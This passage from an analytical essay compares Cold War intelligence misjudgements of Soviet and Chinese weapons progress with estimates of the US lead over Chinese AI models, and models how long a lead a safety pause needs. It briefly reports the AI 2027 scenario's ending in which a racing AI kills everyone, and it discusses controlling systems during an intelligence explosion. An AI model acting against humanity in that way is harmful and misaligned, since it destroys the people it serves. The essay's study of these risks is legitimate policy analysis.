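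People discounted contrary evidence both times, and in the AI case they had less excuse. Western intelligence needed informants, chemists and aerial photographs to learn about the calcium from Bitterfeld, and even then the calcium had two plausible explanations. By December 2024 anyone could download V3 and read how DeepSeek had trained it. But ORE's error was a more serious failure of forecasting, because estimating the date of the Soviet bomb was its job. Raimondo was asking for money in a speech, and Schmidt was giving his opinion.

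The Soviet test also settled more than R1 did. After Truman announced it, nobody could seriously maintain that a Soviet bomb was years away. R1 left more room for dispute because AI models keep improving and nobody agrees on what counts as catching up. More than a year later, estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the best American models still ranged from two months to eight.

Secrecy made the 1949 error last longer. The Soviet government released almost no reliable information, and its public statements were misleading. Gordin quotes the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declaring in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", almost two years before the Soviets had a bomb. American analysts were right not to believe him. DeepSeek, by contrast, published its model, so outsiders could test it within days, and some cut their estimates of the lead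 within weeks.

The stakes of being wrong also differed. The Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly, while DeepSeek's R1 narrowed the American lead over a country that already had good models.

### Was DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment"?

Zakaria accepts Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, but thinks DeepSeek may be the bigger event. He argues that Sputnik was part of a contest between two space programmes, whereas DeepSeek is a private company, and that few people at the time thought the Soviet economy in general was more advanced than the American one.

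Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, favours comparing DeepSeek to Sputnik because of how the United States responded to the satellite. Sputnik did little more than transmit a radio signal, yet it frightened Washington into a crash programme that put Americans on the moon in 1969. This is an argument for responding to DeepSeek as the country responded to Sputnik, but it does not show that the two events were alike.

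Critics object to the "Sputnik moment" label for several reasons. In RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts defines such a moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities, which R1 did not do. He thinks one could come if China pulled ahead by putting cheap models to work across its economy, or if Chinese scientists succeeded with a different kind of AI that American companies had neglected, such as systems modelled on the brain. CSIS objects that DeepSeek depended on American hardware, and that the AI race is "iterative, not a one-shot demonstration" like launching the first satellite. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the not so Sputnik moment*, thinks the comparison reveals more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. Han suggests that the true Sputnik moment came in 2016, when a program from Google's DeepMind beat a human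 player at the board game Go and frightened China.

Roberts makes the best case here. The Soviet Union was the first to put a satellite into orbit, whereas with R1, as with the 1949 bomb, a follower matched something the United States already had, and the surprise was how soon. The hardware objection also supports the comparison with 1949, since the first Soviet bomb copied an American design. The 1949 test is therefore the better comparison for studying how people misjudge a lag, although CSIS's point about one-shot demonstrations counts against it too.

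Sputnik is the better guide to the public reaction. On 26 August 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an *intercontinental ballistic missile* (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another. That was the more dangerous achievement, but the public panicked only after the satellite launch. Similarly, investors ignored the cost of V3 for a month and then sold Nvidia's shares in a day. President Eisenhower tried to calm the country by saying the Soviets had merely "put one small ball in the air", and Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that his popularity plummeted.

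Rampell leaves out another consequence of Sputnik, which is that American intelligence began to overestimate Soviet missiles enormously.

### The missile gap and the bomber gap

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) records how the estimates fell. In February 1960, the agencies projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961, in CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they put the actual number at 10 to 25, and they later decided that even this was somewhat high. A later estimate published by the US State Department says the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site. If each launcher had one missile,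 the 1957 forecast was at least 20 times too high.

American politicians called the supposed Soviet advantage the "missile gap". Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, conclude that the United States was ahead in missiles by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

The analysts knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about how many missiles the factories were making. They decided that the lack of evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none, which was reasonable while they could see so little of the country. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Over the next year, the analysts found that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites.

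They also erred on the high side partly on purpose. CIA's *Watching the Bear* says that intelligence professionals tended towards the most plausible worst case because they believed an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean overspending on defense. A number chosen this way is not a best guess, and it is a mistake to score it as one. Yet ORE did not apply the same logic in 1948, when it would have meant stressing the early date.

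In the 1960 estimate, the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Air Force, whose budget stood to gain most from a Soviet missile threat, predictably expected more, about 200. In September 1961 it still expected about 50, when everyone else had lowered their estimates to 10 to 25. The Air Force was the service that had been right about the Soviet atomic bomb, but its later record suggests that it tended to say the rival was close whatever the evidence.

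The bomber gap a few years earlier began with an air display in 1955. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, and analysts inferred that there might be 40 in all. In March 1956 American intelligence predicted 400 Bisons and 300 of another heavy bomber, the Bear, in service by mid-1959. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears, so the forecast was at least 3.5 times the actual number.

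In 1954, before the air display, American analysts had projected about 100 Soviet heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. That estimate was good, but the surprise of the display led them to replace it with a much worse one.

Just after the announcement of Kimi K3, Fedasiuk cut his estimate of the Chinese lag to weeks. He may have overreacted in the same way, although the Artificial Analysis index gives his estimate some support.

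### The German, Soviet and Chinese bombs

The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. That was an overestimate, as Germany never came close. Ord finds that German scientists apparently did not even consider a bomb that used fast neutrons. A slow-neutron bomb would have fizzled, because the heat would have driven the uranium apart before much of it could react. In 2005, Steury still described the physicist Werner Heisenberg as on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's account or Wellerstein's.

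Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, quotes Houghton's verdict that Groves's wartime intelligence on the German programme was "immensely successful". Yet Groves made one of the worst forecasts of the Soviet bomb, because he based it on his opinion of Soviet industry, whereas his agents in Europe had been able to inspect German laboratories.

The forecast of the Soviet hydrogen bomb is harder to score. In the CIA's *NIE 65* (1953), approved on 9 June, American agencies reported no evidence that the Soviets were developing one. They thought a full-scale test based on what Fuchs had passed on was "very unlikely" before mid-1954, but allowed that smaller tests of fusion reactions might come by mid-1953. On 8 August the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, claimed that his country had the hydrogen bomb too. The interagency atomic committee responded in a CIA bulletin (1953) that it had detected no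 hydrogen bomb explosion and that, until it did, it would not consider the Soviets to have a militarily significant weapon. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear bomb four days after Malenkov's speech (Atomic Heritage Foundation).

The Wilson Center says the timing shocked the United States. Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, denied this, replying to Malenkov that Americans had "never assumed" the weapon was beyond the Russians, according to a chronology kept by ICAAD, a human-rights group. Whether the June forecast failed depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The device the Soviets tested in August 1953 got some of its energy from fusion, but they did not test a two-stage weapon, the design the Americans used, until late 1955, according to the National Security Archive (2018). If "full-scale" meant a two-stage weapon, the analysts were right with more than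 a year to spare.

The Americans forecast China's first nuclear test better than the Soviet one, but they repeated an old mistake. In an earlier estimate, released through The Black Vault, analysts had judged that China might test a bomb by early 1964 but more likely in late 1964 or beyond. In CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (26 August 1964), analysts had to reconcile conflicting evidence. Satellite photographs showed a test site at Lop Nor that could be ready in about two months, but the only reactor they had found that could make plutonium had probably started too late to supply a bomb before mid-1965.

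They admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site when no bomb was nearly ready, but they explained this away as uneven progress and concluded that the test would come after the end of the year. China tested 51 days later, on 16 October.

The Chinese bomb used uranium-235, not plutonium. In CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962), analysts judged that an enrichment plant at Lanzhou probably could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1965, and in August 1964 they still thought the plant was incomplete. As with the calcium from Bitterfeld, they had good evidence that the rival was further along, but they set it aside because it conflicted with their figures for fissile material.

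This time the error was only a few months, and it did little harm. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had warned the public on 29 September that a Chinese test was approaching. On the day of the test, President Lyndon Johnson said in the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) that it came as "no surprise". A forecast made after the test was further off. A document at the National Security Archive shows that American analysts believed China could not achieve thermonuclear weapons until after 1970, but China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

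| Case | Forecast or fear | Outcome | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany would be first | no bomb | overrated |
| Soviet atomic bomb | July 1948: mid-1953 | August 1949 | underrated |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | June 1953: full-scale test very unlikely before mid-1954 | partial fusion, August 1953; two-stage, late 1955 | depends on definition |
| Soviet heavy bombers | March 1956: 700 by mid-1959 | fewer than 100 Bisons built, about 100 Bears in service | overrated |
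| Soviet ICBMs | December 1957: 500 by mid-1961 at the latest | 10 to 25 launchers at most, September 1961 | overrated |
| Chinese atomic bomb | August 1964: after the end of 1964 | October 1964 | slightly underrated |
| Chinese hydrogen bomb | after October 1964: not until after 1970 | June 1967 | underrated |
| Chinese AI models | 2023–2024: two years behind or more | 4 to 14 months behind | underrated |

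### What so few cases can support

The table seems to show that Americans tended to expect a rival's first working example too late, and then to expect too many copies too soon. This happened in 1949 too. ORE expected the first bomb too late, and by October air force intelligence judged that the Soviets had the means to bomb the American north-west.

A plausible reason is that once a rival has decided to build a first example, its success depends mainly on its ability, which outsiders often underrate. How many it then builds is a choice. American analysts assumed that the Soviets would want as many Bison bombers and early ICBMs as they could make. The Soviets could have built far more than they did, but they were never satisfied with the Bison and found the first ICBM too cumbersome, so they waited for something better.

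The evidence for this pattern is weak. Five of the cases concern a first example and have an error in a clear direction, and in four of those the Americans underrated the rival. A fair coin comes up heads at least four times in five tosses 19 percent of the time. The cases are also not independent, since most involve the same agencies, and in several the analysts were reacting to their previous mistake.

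The two surprises are also famous partly because the forecasts were bad. A researcher writing in Good Authority points out that inquiries and news investigations expose intelligence failures but not routine, competent work. A list of well-known cases will therefore make forecasters look worse than they are.

Larger collections of cases help show which way forecasts tend to err. The same researcher finds that since the 1960s American intelligence has underestimated other countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as it has overestimated it, with Iraq in 2003 as the major exception. *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper, describes an uneven record, with errors in both directions. The ten-to-one ratio is a strong tendency, but it comes from nuclear programmes, which governments hide, and may not apply to AI companies that publish their models.

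Even a very wrong forecast does not prove that the forecaster reasoned badly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, gives the example of a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses. He may have misjudged, or he may have been unlucky, and we could tell which only from a large set of such judgments. ORE, Raimondo and Schmidt gave no percentages, so nobody can check their confidence even that way.

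The cases better support a claim about the size of the errors. In most of them the forecast was wrong by a factor of about two or more, and the largest error was an overestimate of Soviet missiles. Someone who knew only about 1949 and DeepSeek would learn to shorten every estimate of an American lead, but doing so in 1957 would have made a bad forecast worse.

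## How long a lead the American lead strategies need

Americans who want to stay ahead of China in AI disagree about how far ahead they need to be, partly because they want the lead for different purposes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked for "a healthy lead, say 2 years" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Anthropic called for a lead of 12 to 24 months in its 2026 position paper, *2028*.

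Amodei has written about the lead in several essays, including *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story about competition between two invented companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China.

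| Text | Date | Length of lead | If the lead is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | about two years | two months would leave no margin for safety |
| Amodei | October 2024 | a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one" | authoritarian states might overpower democracies |
| Amodei | January 2025 | sole possession of very powerful AI, at least for a time | China might take the lead by concentrating on military uses |
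| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | six months in mid-2026, as a forecast | no minimum given |
| Amodei | January 2026 | a few years at most | less room for caution |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | a few months would mean a neck-and-neck race |
| Amodei | June 2026 | three years, as an example of an overwhelming lead | no minimum given |

The *AI 2027* forecast was a good one, since most measurements in the summer of 2026 put the best Chinese models four to six months behind. Aschenbrenner's two years was also a common estimate of the lead when he wrote, so he was asking the country to keep a lead many people thought it had. Anthropic is asking for a longer lead than the country has, since even CAISI's eight months, the longest lag measured that spring, is two-thirds of the company's minimum.

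### Buying time for safety

Aschenbrenner expects an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and improve very quickly. He thinks the United States may have to stop for perhaps six months in the middle of it to make sure it can control its systems, which would use up part of its lead. Amodei wants to deny China chips so that democracies have a lead they can use to build AI more carefully. He doubts this could work for more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

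A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but nearly all of a seven-month lead. Neither writer explains how long the safety work would take, and nobody knows, so six months is best read as an example.

A company's lead over its American rivals matters too. In *AI 2027*, other American companies release models in July 2027 that are nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. If OpenBrain alone paused for six months, an American competitor could overtake it whatever China did. Amodei wants a common legal framework to handle the race between companies in democracies. Without one, chip controls could extend the lead over China but leave each company too afraid of its American rivals to slow down.

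*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to a design whose reasoning people can read, which lets them catch dangerous behaviour as it emerges, and the AI then helps them make its successors safe. Merging the projects gives OpenBrain more computing power, so it loses less of its lead by slowing down. The scenario is fiction, so it can't establish how many months this would take in reality.

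Anthropic has already used a lead this way on a small scale. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Kimi K3 was still well behind Mythos Preview at hacking in July, so the defenders had at least three months. That was long enough to fix many bugs in a browser, but organisations that update their software slowly would need longer.

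### Bargaining from strength

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous systems. Amodei's 2024 "entente" proposal starts with a coalition of democracies. The coalition would use military superiority as a threat and access to AI's benefits as an incentive, and keep adding members until its adversaries were better off giving up the competition.

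Aschenbrenner says the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for nonproliferation, and calls this the only path "that's been shown to work". Amodei compares his coalition to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

The history does not fit the argument very well. Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in December 1953, more than four years after the American monopoly had ended. The Soviet Union helped write the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union, rivals that both had the bomb, agreed to keep it from others.

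The United States tried to bargain while it had a monopoly. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and went on building its bomb, even though the American monopoly would last another three years. This is the closest precedent for bargaining from a lead, but one refusal doesn't prove that a bigger lead would fail.

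The lead would have to be long enough for China to believe that it cannot catch up, which is harder to achieve than being ahead. Published estimates of the lead range from weeks to nine months, so Chinese leaders can reasonably expect to catch up. A two-year lead would be more convincing, although a government that expected to steal the leading model might still hold out.

China would also have to trust the offer. Aschenbrenner promises noninterference, but Amodei hopes that democracies will use AI to get uncensored information past autocratic governments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wants democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read both would have good reason to ask which policy Washington would follow once China had stopped competing. A larger American lead would also leave China less able to respond if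 Washington broke its promise.

### Gaining a lasting advantage

In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips. If China could not get the chips, the world would be *unipolar*, with only the United States and its allies having such AI. Because AI can help build better AI, Amodei thought a temporary lead might become a durable one. He had earlier imagined an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

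Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to the American advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology. The comparison depends on his expectation that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then be worth at least ten ordinary years, so two or three years would match the Gulf War advantage. If military progress only doubled in speed, a two-year lead would be worth four ordinary years.

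Amodei goes much further. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, a gap of more than four centuries. He gives no calculation to support the comparison.

A country with a lead in AI also has to turn it into something that can win a war. Anthropic says a government could put a new capability for finding software flaws or steering drone swarms into use within weeks, but someone would still have to build the drones. The United States had only 13 bombs two years into its nuclear monopoly, which shows how slowly a lead can turn into weapons. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if software could do most of what is needed to win, for example by shutting down the rival's forces. Aschenbrenner thinks this is plausible, but the published hacking tests were far too small to show it.

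Anthropic does not think the competition has a finish line. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing, and China matches the 2028 American models in 2029 or 2030. On this view, no lead of fixed length is enough, because the leader has to keep renewing it.

### Would AI research by AI widen the gap?

Both the Soviet Union and DeepSeek caught up sooner than most people expected, but the next follower may not. If AI speeds up AI research, each month of lead will be worth more than it is now.

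Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. The gap in points is the lag in years multiplied by this pace:

- At 14 points a year, a lag of seven months is 7/12 × 14, or about 8 points. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out five months later.
- At 28 points a year, the same lag is about 16 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and Claude Fable 5, which came out almost 14 months later.

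This arithmetic assumes the follower speeds up too. Suppose the leader's pace doubles when its models become good enough to do research, and the follower's pace doubles seven months later, when its models reach the same level. The gap grows from 8 points to 16 over those seven months and then stops growing. If the follower never speeds up, the gap reaches 22 points after a year and keeps widening by 14 points a year.

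*AI 2027* describes a scenario with a much larger change. By June 2027, AI has made OpenBrain's progress on algorithms ten times as fast. Overall progress is only about five times as fast, because algorithms account for about half of it and computing power, which still grows at its normal rate, accounts for the rest. At that pace, a seven-month lag would equal about 41 points, more than the 36 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5.

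The pace of AI progress has already more than doubled once, and the gap between American and Chinese models hardly grew. By Epoch AI's figures, models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. Just before the first reasoning models came out, the best American model was 4.7 points ahead of the best Chinese one. In mid-August 2026 the lead was 5.2 points, after swinging between less than 3 points and more than 13. Measured in time, it had shrunk from about nine months of progress at the old pace to between four and five months at the new one. The scores can be off by a few points, and two dates are not much evidence, but they suggest that Chinese companies sped up as well.

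They could do so because the reasoning method was easy to copy once OpenAI had shown that it worked. A company can more easily keep an AI that does research to itself, as OpenBrain does when it decides not to release its Agent-2 model. So the speed-up of 2024 is only a partial guide to the next one, which may have begun. Fable 5.2 gained 14 points over Fable 5 in about five months, which would take a year at the usual rate, though a single jump does not establish a new trend.

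Theft is the most serious threat to a lead of this kind. Aschenbrenner thinks that someone could explain the key algorithms in a one-hour call, and that American companies protect them so badly that China will steal them. A stolen automated AI researcher would be worse, because China could use it to start its own intelligence explosion, and could overtake the United States by being less cautious. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents take under two hours to copy Agent-2, which has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. A longer lead doesn't prevent theft and makes it more rewarding. In the story, though, DeepCent has to run the stolen model on far fewer chips, because China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power.

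Distillation is easier to stop, because it only works on models that outsiders can use. But a company that withholds its best model gives up the income from selling access to it. When American companies do sell access, they also give buyers help with research. Anthropic says Chinese companies already use American models to speed up their own AI work, so China gets some of the speedup too.

Limited computing power slows the leader. In *AI 2027*, an enormous workforce of AI programmers makes progress on algorithms only four times as fast. *AI 2027* also predicts diminishing returns, so that even research at 100 times the normal speed would soon run into hard limits. But the side with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A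 runaway lead therefore seems possible, but only if the leader can keep its research models secret and its rival short of chips.

Even then, a wider gap would not necessarily give more time for safety. If both sides gain 28 points a year and the leader pauses with a 16-point lead, the follower catches up in seven months, the same time it needs to close an 8-point gap at the old pace. Acceleration makes the lead more useful as a weapon but does not lengthen the pause. The pause might still achieve more if AI speeds up safety research too.

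### Does seeking a lead defeat itself?

Some critics think the United States should not pursue such a lead at all. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls Amodei's entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account of a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that governments in the twentieth century failed to eliminate threats to all humanity because they put national security first.

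Aschenbrenner's own assumptions support this objection. If a lead of months could let the United States destroy China's nuclear deterrent, China would have strong reason to prevent that lead by racing, stealing the model or attacking American data centers. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger in a footnote, writing that each side will be tempted to disable the other's computing clusters before falling permanently behind. In *AI 2027*, some Chinese leaders discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to neutralize the American advantage in chips, and the United States responds to the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks.

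The Soviet case offers some support too. The bombing of Hiroshima and Truman's decision to build a hydrogen bomb seem to have sped up the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bomb programs, though the Soviets would probably have built both weapons anyway.

Amodei answers the critics in *The Adolescence of Technology* by arguing that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democracies stopped, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He also thinks China will develop its own chip industry whatever the US government does.

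Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would collapse because a country could gain too much by cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheats could win outright.

These are good reasons to doubt that the United States could safely stop on its own, but weaker reasons to seek a decisive lead. If a few months' advantage is tempting enough to break a treaty for, it is also enough to make the losing side desperate. Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid this by offering China a deal in time, but China would have to trust the offer.

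A modest lead meant for safety work should worry China less than one meant for military dominance, but China can't tell from outside which kind the United States is seeking. American rhetoric doesn't make it clearer. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei compares the chip sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Amodei may also be too quick to dismiss the possibility of enforcing an agreement to slow down. The export controls he wants only work if governments can find out where large numbers of advanced chips are, and an agreement would need the same information. Governments would also need to know what is being trained on the chips, which they can't learn by counting them. But if governments cannot track chips well enough to support an agreement, it is hard to see how they could track them well enough to keep China years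 behind.

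## How to plan when the length of a lead is uncertain

A six-month pause of the kind Aschenbrenner has in mind works only if the rival needs more than six months to catch up. In 2026, published estimates of the American lead ranged from a few weeks to about a year. A planner who uses an estimate of seven months, which would leave a month to spare, also needs to know how likely that guess is to be too long.

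### The chance that a lead outlasts a plan

A plan that needs time T has enough if the length of the lead, L, is greater than T, so the planner needs to estimate the probability P(L > T). L has to be the forward-looking lag, the time until the rival reaches the leader's present level, because a leader that pauses stays at that level while the rival catches up.

The numbers that follow are an illustration, not a forecast. Take a median lead of seven months, so that the lead is as likely to be longer as shorter. Seven months was Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025, though Epoch measured the backward-looking lag. Suppose also that the lead is as likely to fall below half the median as to exceed twice the median. A *lognormal distribution* has this property, because the logarithm of the lead follows an ordinary bell curve. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the lead falls between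 4.2 and 11.5 months about two times in three, and between 3 and 16 months nine times in ten. Then

P(L > T) = Φ((ln 7 − ln T) / 0.5)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a six-month plan the expression in brackets comes to 0.31, and the probability is 0.62. For a three-month plan it is 0.95. So the pause that seemed to leave a month to spare runs out of time almost four times in ten.

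Even this assumes that seven months is roughly right. In July 1948 the CIA's analysts overestimated the time to the first Soviet bomb by a factor of 4.3. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the estimate is four times too long, in which case the median lead is really 1.75 months. A six-month plan then has less than a 1 percent chance of working, and a three-month plan has 14 percent. Weighting the two cases gives:

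- for six months, 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.50
- for three months, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.79

The 20 percent is a guess, and so is almost everything else here, so it is worth seeing what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | 3-month plan | 6-month plan | 12-month plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 7 months, log standard deviation 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| The same, with a 20% chance that the lead is a quarter as long | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
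| The same, with a 20% chance that the lead is half as long | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| The same, with a 20% chance that the lead is four times as long | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Median 7 months, log standard deviation 1 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Median 4 months, log standard deviation 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Median 11 months, log standard deviation 0.5 | over 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

The median matters most for the six-month plan. In 2026, analysts published lag estimates of four months and 11 months. The plan probably fails if the lag is four months and probably works if it is 11.

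The chance that the lead has been badly overestimated most reduces the odds of success for the three-month plan, which had looked almost certain to work. The six-month plan usually fails whether the estimate is two or four times too long, so the difference hardly matters. The chance of an underestimate matters most for long plans. A planner who would dismiss a year-long pause as hopeless because its chance of success is 0.14 should reconsider if there is a real chance that the lead is much longer than it looks.

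### Theft and late news

These calculations treat catching up as gradual, but a rival that steals the leader's best model could catch up in a day. The simplest way to include this is to assume a fixed chance of theft each month, h. If theft ends the lead outright and has nothing to do with the rival's own progress, the plan's chance of success becomes

P(L > T) × (1 − h)^T

Any value of h is guesswork. Recorded Future judged in May 2025 that China was almost certain to go on using economic espionage, but that does not show how often the espionage succeeds. If h is 2 percent a month, the probability for the six-month plan falls from 0.50 to 0.44, and for the three-month plan from 0.79 to 0.75. If h is 5 percent, they fall to 0.37 and 0.68.

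Theft matters more to a country with a long lead and a long plan. With a median lead of two years and the same spread, a 12-month plan has a 0.92 chance of working if nobody steals anything. If there is a 2 percent chance each month of a theft that ends the lead, the plan's chance of working drops to 0.72. If the monthly chance is 5 percent, it drops to 0.50.

A constant h is crude. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, so theft might shorten the lead without ending it. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that stealing a cyberweapon's code gives the thief the weapon itself, unlike stealing the design of a physical weapon, which the thief still has to build.

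A leader may also learn too late that its lead has ended. It can limit the harm from a short lead by ending its pause as soon as the rival draws level, but only if it notices. If the rival draws level two months into a six-month pause, a leader that finds out at once can resume on equal terms, but one that finds out three months later resumes three months behind.

Nothing like the filters that detected the Soviet test will detect an unreleased AI model. If Chinese companies hide their models for two months longer than American companies do, every lead measured from public releases is two months too long, and a plan that needs T months requires a measured lead of T + 2 months. Assuming the 20 percent chance of a bad overestimate and no theft, this lowers the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.32 for the six-month plan and from 0.79 to 0.60 for the three-month plan. Two months of hidden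 progress lowers these probabilities more than a 5 percent monthly chance of theft does.

### What each mistake costs

If a leader overrates its lead, it pauses for too long, and a rival country that may take fewer precautions overtakes it and then has the most capable AI. A leader that underrates its lead races unnecessarily and skips safety work it had time to do.

Underrating a lead is harder to notice afterwards, because nobody sees the pause that could have happened. The Manhattan Project may be an example. Its physicists kept going partly because they feared a German bomb, even though Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology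 races* (2023). But fear of Germany cannot explain all the risks, because the project kept taking unnecessary ones after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

They also cite the missile gap. When the United States discovered in 1961 that it had overestimated the Soviet missile force, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had built over 1,000, most of them after the discovery, so the bad estimate can explain only the start of the build-up.

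Racing can also turn a comfortable lead into a close contest, because it gives the other side a reason to race. This is one of the main arguments in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which adds that people may overestimate the benefits of winning.

A planner can combine the two costs with the probabilities. Let A be the cost of pausing when the lead turns out too short, and B the cost of not pausing when it was long enough. Pausing is the better bet when

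A / B < P(L > T) / (1 − P(L > T))

At 0.50 the right-hand side is 1, so the six-month pause is worth taking only if a needless race is worse than falling behind. At 0.79 it is 3.8, so the three-month pause is worth taking unless falling behind is almost four times as bad as racing needlessly. A shorter pause also achieves less, which reduces B, but B would have to be much smaller to reverse the conclusion.

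The value of an extra month is hard to estimate. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the scenario, which uses figures from the AI Futures Project, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At that speed, if all three companies delayed by one more month, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about two percentage points. The inputs are very pessimistic, and a leader that slowed down alone would reduce the risk by less.

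### What formal race models add

Rivals respond to what the leader does, but the analysis so far has assumed that they progress at their own speed. Several researchers have modeled these responses.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

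Suppose both of two teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by setting its safety below s − Δ, so its chance of success would be slightly less than that. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). Cutting corners therefore does not pay if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower, so it chooses

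s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose that taking full precautions, rather than none, slows a project by six months. A leader three months ahead then has Δ = 0.5. At an enmity of 1, it takes half the precautions and runs a 50 percent risk of disaster, while at an enmity of 0.5 it can take all of them.

Armstrong and colleagues assume here that both sides know the gap, but the same setup can show what a mistake would do. Keep the real lead at three months and the enmity at 1:

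- A leader that thinks it is only six weeks ahead sets its safety at 0.25. It wins, with a 75 percent risk of disaster.
- A leader that thinks it is six months ahead takes full precautions. A rival that knows the true gap can then win with its safety just under 0.5. The risk of disaster is about 50 percent, the same as with a correct estimate, but the leader has lost.

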